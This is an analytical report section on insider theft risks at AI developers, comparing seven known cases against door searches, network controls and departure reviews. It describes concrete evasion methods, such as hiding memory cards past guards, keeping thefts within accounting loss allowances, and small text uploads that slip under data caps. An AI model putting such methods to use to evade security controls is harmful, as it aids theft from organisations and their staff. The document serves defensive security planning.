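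Strict rules can drive people away. Dean Ball, a researcher then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A loss of trust could also weaken security directly, because colleagues may see odd behaviour that no log records, and resentful staff would probably report less of it. The fictional programmer's colleagues did not report him even though nothing suggests they distrusted their employer.

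Whistleblowers are especially likely to set off false alarms. An employee collecting evidence that the company has hidden a safety problem may open files outside their normal work, copy documents, contact outsiders and then resign. The software is designed to flag much the same behavior in thieves. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place protected reporting channels at the second of their five levels, alongside offboarding. Such a channel is of little use if the managers an employee accuses can read the monitoring alerts about that employee.

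A company can reduce this conflict by concentrating its most intrusive monitoring on the weight files. A thief needs those files, while a whistleblower can usually make the case with emails, test results or memos. Monitoring is harder to narrow in this way when the company is protecting research ideas, which may appear in any message. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fourth-level programme that combines building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content of communications. Staff under that programme would struggle to report anything confidentially from a work account.

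Monitoring also creates sensitive data that the company has to protect. A file on each employee's travel, relationships and finances would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe or blackmail. Rules about foreign contacts fall most heavily on staff with family abroad. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Just Security cites a report that US officials had considered barring foreign employees from access to frontier models, until the industry objected. Excluding people by nationality would remove many innocent employees and would not stop a citizen who steals for money or out of conviction.

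### What people carry in their heads

No search or log review can find what a departing researcher remembers. The July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focuses on algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, some of which fit into a few sentences. Of the report's 44 attack methods, six are new compared with RAND's earlier work on weights, and two of those concern what employees remember. One is the risk from former employees, which the experts rated feasible even for the least capable attackers. The other is elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret without the employee noticing.

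A former employee may not know which parts of their knowledge belong to the company. Someone who has spent three years learning which training methods fail can save a new employer months of work without reproducing any document. A company can forbid former staff to disclose trade secrets, but California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The restrictions that Thiergart and colleagues propose for former custodians would have to comply with such laws.

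Some employers, especially in finance, pay people to stay at home during a long notice period, known as garden leave. The delay can protect some ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an innovation may give an advantage for only weeks, or for years. Three months of leave would outlast a small improvement that rivals are about to discover anyway, but not a method that would otherwise stay secret for three years.

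The RAND report's main remedy is to limit what each person learns. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas at a time. Someone who leaves then knows only part of the sensitive research. But researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so this rule can slow their work.

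Model weights are too large to memorize. Reciting a trillion numbers at one per second would take about 32,000 years. A departing employee who wants the model therefore has to take the file, which gives the company some chance to stop them. Unlike someone with the weights, someone who leaves with an insight still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to build a model, although the same insight may improve many later models.

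Unlike the weights themselves, the encryption keys that protect them can be short enough to memorize. Cryptocurrency wallets convert 256 bits of secret data into 24 ordinary words, and a determined employee could learn a key in the same form. Replacing the key when that employee leaves protects the files still inside the company, but not an encrypted copy taken earlier, because the old key still opens it. A company should therefore keep such keys in hardware that can use them without revealing them to anyone.

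## Known insider cases tested against each check

Seven publicly known cases provide a rough test of door searches, network controls and departure reviews. Three involve people who carried material out of a nuclear institute or an intelligence agency. The other four concern AI companies: document uploads at Google, a civil claim by xAI, the spread of Meta's LLaMA weights, and a pending criminal case over a hidden recorder at OpenAI. Only Leonid Smirnov, Harold Martin and Linwei Ding have been convicted. The facts of the other cases rest partly on the insider's own account or on claims that have not been tested at trial.

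### Enriched uranium from the Luch institute

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% between May and September 1992. He took 50 to 70 grams at a time, on 20 to 25 occasions, and stored it on his balcony. He later told the American television programme *Frontline* that inflation had eroded his salary. The strictest international category of nuclear material begins at 5 kg of uranium-235, and his haul contained a little over a quarter of that amount.

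Material accounting missed the theft because the plant's accounts allowed for losing about 3% of its uranium in processing. Smirnov wasted less than that and kept the difference, so the books still balanced. With a 3% allowance, a plant has to process only 50 kg of uranium for a theft of 1.5 kg to pass as normal waste.

The police caught Smirnov by luck. In October 1992 he set off for Moscow to look for a buyer and met some neighbours at the railway station. Officers arrested the neighbours on suspicion of stealing batteries from their workplace, detained him too, and found the uranium in his luggage. A court sentenced him to three years' probation.

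Luch had no radiation monitors at its exits at the time. A doorway monitor would probably have stopped Smirnov, since each load was many times the few grams of uranium that testers typically use. Even if shielding had cut the chance of an alarm to 10% per trip, 20 trips would have given an 88% chance of at least one alarm. A departure review would not have helped, because he had not resigned.

### Two removals from the National Security Agency

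Harold Martin worked for at least seven private contractors between 1993 and 2016, with assignments at the NSA and other agencies. He took secret papers and computer files home for about two decades. In August 2016, FBI agents searched his house in Maryland and seized thousands of pages, along with storage devices that prosecutors estimated held 50 TB of data, not all of it classified. That is enough space for 25 copies of a 2 TB model. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of wilfully retaining national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given anything to anyone else.

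Politico reported in 2019 that the Russian security company Kaspersky had received odd Twitter messages, linked the sender's account to Martin and alerted the NSA. The discovery did not come from a search at the door.

Random searches should have caught Martin if each trip had carried an independent chance of detection. If that chance were 4.5%, as in the earlier example of guards who search one person in 20, someone who made 200 trips would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of never being caught. Nobody has published the number of trips Martin made, but he had many opportunities. The searches most likely kept failing for the same reason. Guards who mostly looked into bags would not find a drive in a pocket, and a secret document in a folder looks much like any other paper. A full search of everyone leaving, combined with a ban on storage devices, would probably have found something over so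 many years.

He worked for seven employers and so changed jobs at least six times, which also gave several chances to catch him in a departure review. It is not publicly known whether any of those employers examined his records. A limit on outbound network traffic would not have affected the material he carried out.

Edward Snowden's case is a harder test for a door search. He was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he copied a large number of secret files. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong and gave them to journalists. The agency learned the extent of the loss only when the stories began to appear. US prosecutors charged him that June with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since then and became a citizen in 2022, so no court has tried him. He admits taking the files but disputes official estimates of how many he took.

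In his memoir *Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden wrote that he copied files onto small memory cards and took them past the guards in a sock, in his cheek or inside a Rubik's Cube. An exit search could easily have missed such a card. Monitoring the copying was more promising because, by his account, it was slow. A 2016 report by the US House intelligence committee, parts of which he and his supporters dispute, dated the start of his mass downloads to the summer of 2012. But Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site.

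That timing also affects what a departure review could have found. Snowden left one contractor, Dell, in March 2013 and joined another, Booz Allen Hamilton. He never gave notice there, but asked for medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. A review of his last months at Dell might have uncovered the downloads while he was still in Hawaii, but a review at the end of his second job would have started after the files were in Hong Kong.

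### Uploads from Google

The US Justice Department alleged in March 2024 that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had stolen more than 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets. The files concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. According to the indictment, he copied text from company files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, so he never had to carry anything past a guard.

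A Chinese technology company began paying the Google engineer $14,800 a month in June 2022 without his supervisors' knowledge, according to the indictment as summarised in WRAL's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firm*. In November 2023 he sought money for his own start-up at an investor conference in Beijing and told the audience about his experience with Google's computing platform.

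Google noticed another upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. A few days later Google learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access and found the year of uploads in its older logs. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while he was in China, so that the company's entry records would falsely show him at work.

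A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August, a federal judge upheld the trade-secret conviction but acquitted him of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. By October, Ding was appealing and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

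Searching Ding at the door would have found nothing. A cap on outbound data would not have stopped him either, because 2,000 pages of plain text come to only about 6 MB. Monitoring uploads to personal accounts did work, but only after a year of undetected uploads.

The case is a good test of how far back a departure review should look. Ding's last day was to be in early January 2024, about eight months after the main series of uploads ended. A 60-day review would have covered the December upload but not that series. A 130-day review would also have missed the series, and the CERT study by Moore and colleagues found little to gain from looking back further than that. A reviewer who took the December upload seriously would have had good reason to read the older logs, which Google still had. Google did open those logs, but because of a speech in Beijing rather than the upload.

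### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a California federal court in August 2025. It alleged that on 25 July he copied confidential files about its Grok models from a company laptop to storage he controlled, and that he resigned three days later to join OpenAI. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, and Li then admitted in writing that he had taken files. These are civil allegations, and the early court orders did not decide whether they are true.

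In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI. The same judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to amend it.

If xAI's dates are right, monitoring that started when Li gave notice would have begun three days after the copying. A review on the day he resigned, if it also covered the previous week, would have caught the copying two weeks before xAI did.

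A door search would probably have been useless, since an employee with a company laptop can copy files from it anywhere. Software on the laptop that blocked unapproved drives and uploads to private accounts could have prevented the transfer.

### The spread of Meta's LLaMA weights

LLaMA is the only one of the seven cases in which a language model's weights certainly leaked. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the online forum 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing link through which each downloader also passes the data to others. The leaker's identity is not publicly known, and no criminal charges have been announced.

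The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these 118 billion parameters take up 236 GB, which a 1 Gbit/s line can carry in about half an hour.

Meta sent the files to approved recipients, and one of them, or someone with access to a recipient's copy, evidently passed them on. Searching people at Meta's doors, capping its outbound traffic and reviewing its departing staff would therefore all have missed the leak. Letting researchers use the models only on Meta's own servers might have prevented it.

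The loss was modest by later standards, since Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The most recent case involved a device that was brought into the office. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

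On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent, and everything below about his conduct is an allegation.

The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI then installed one, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan checking behind the television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The complaint also cites a second recorder, in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, and footage of him on about six occasions in September near the room, which he had no authority to use. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that a chatbot account linked to his wife allegedly received questions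 about building a continuous recorder and encrypting a memory card.

OpenAI fired him. In its October statement, the company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since added that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a company has many confidential files that are neither weights nor code.

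Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. If so, recordings had been leaving the building for weeks before anyone looked behind the television. The defence replies that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

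A magistrate judge first ordered Alfozan held, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the hearing date. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

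A search at the entrance, backed by a ban on recording devices, would have had the best chance of preventing the alleged bugging. An exit search could have found a recorder as someone carried it out with the audio still on it. But few companies search people at ordinary offices, and this was a conference room rather than a secure area for storing weights. Regular sweeps are a weaker substitute. This recorder had apparently been in place for two days, and a monthly sweep has only about a 7% chance of falling within any given two-day period.

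Network controls designed for weights would not have stopped the recordings. An hour of speech at 64 kilobits per second is only about 29 MB, and a recorder with its own wireless link can bypass the company's network. Monitoring could have flagged the alleged Dropbox uploads if they came from a company machine. Photographs of a screen create no outbound traffic, so only a ban on phones and cameras addresses them.

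A departure review would not have started in time, because Alfozan had not resigned. The FBI says that he, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). An employer would not normally know about such tickets, and someone planning to flee could ignore a travel-reporting rule like the one in the draft SL5 standard.

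### No confirmed insider theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no company, court or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an insider stole the weights of a frontier model from its developer. The Google and OpenAI cases, the most prominent AI insider cases of the year, concern documents and conversations. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks began with people outside the developers' staff.

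Thefts may still have happened without becoming public. If each theft has a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that three thefts all stay secret is 51%. Even a developer that noticed a theft might prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The same problem affects any estimate of which route thieves prefer. Suppose insiders commit ten thefts using drives and ten over a network. If one in ten of the drive thefts becomes public, and five in ten of the network thefts do because computers keep logs, the public will know of one drive theft and five network thefts. Network thefts will then make up 83% of known cases, though they are only half of all thefts. Even without this bias, seven cases would be far too few to estimate *s*, the share of thefts that pass a door check.

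Selection bias may also make door searches look worse than they are. No exit search uncovered any of the seven cases, but successful searches seldom lead to a trial or a headline, because finding a drive in someone's pocket usually ends the matter and the employer may deal with it privately. The list also favours insiders who made mistakes or wanted publicity, and a careful spy is much less likely to appear in it. Smirnov travelled with the uranium in his luggage, Martin apparently sent strange messages, and Snowden went to the press.

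Most of the cases also concern things much smaller than weights, which distorts the comparison. Network caps look nearly worthless against Ding's few megabytes of text, but they would probably work much better against files as large as weights.

A model's size used to help door searches catch a thief, but it no longer does. When Snowden left Hawaii in 2013, the largest microSD cards in common use held 64 GB, so a thief would have needed eight of them for a 0.5 TB model. One card now holds four such models. None of the AI cases is a confirmed theft on a carried drive, but the NSA cases suggest that a company that closed its network would have to take this kind of theft seriously.

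### The cases side by side

In the table, "door search" means a thorough search of everyone leaving, with radiation monitors at a nuclear site and a device ban elsewhere. "Network control" covers both caps on outbound data and monitoring of transfers. The last three columns give a judgement of whether each check would probably have caught the insider.

| Case and legal status | What left, and by what route | How it came to light | Door search | Network control | Departure review |
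|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smirnov, 1992: convicted | 1.5 kg of enriched uranium, carried out in small amounts | Chance arrest at a railway station | Yes | No | No, he had not resigned |
| Martin, until 2016: pleaded guilty | Secret papers and files, carried home over two decades | Tip about Twitter messages | Probably, over so many trips | No | Possibly, at one of several job changes |
| Snowden, 2013: charged, never tried; admits taking files | Secret files on memory cards | Press publication | Doubtful, the cards were tiny | Cap no; monitoring of downloads possibly | Possibly at Dell; too late at Booz Allen |
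| Ding, 2022–2023: trade-secret conviction stands, on appeal | Google's AI chip and data-centre documents, uploaded to a personal account | Upload alert, then news of a pitch to investors | No | Cap no; upload monitoring yes, but late | Yes, if it covered more than eight months |
| Li, 2025: civil allegations | Allegedly files about Grok, copied to personal storage | Log review two weeks after he resigned | Probably not | Probably, by blocking unapproved transfers | Yes, if it covered the days before notice |
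| LLaMA, 2023: no known charges | Model weights, posted online after Meta had shared them | Public posting | No | No | No |
| Alfozan, 2026: charged, presumed innocent | Allegedly recorded conversations, uploaded files and photographs | Staff found the recorder | Possibly; an entrance search would be better | Recordings no; alleged uploads possibly | No, he had not resigned |
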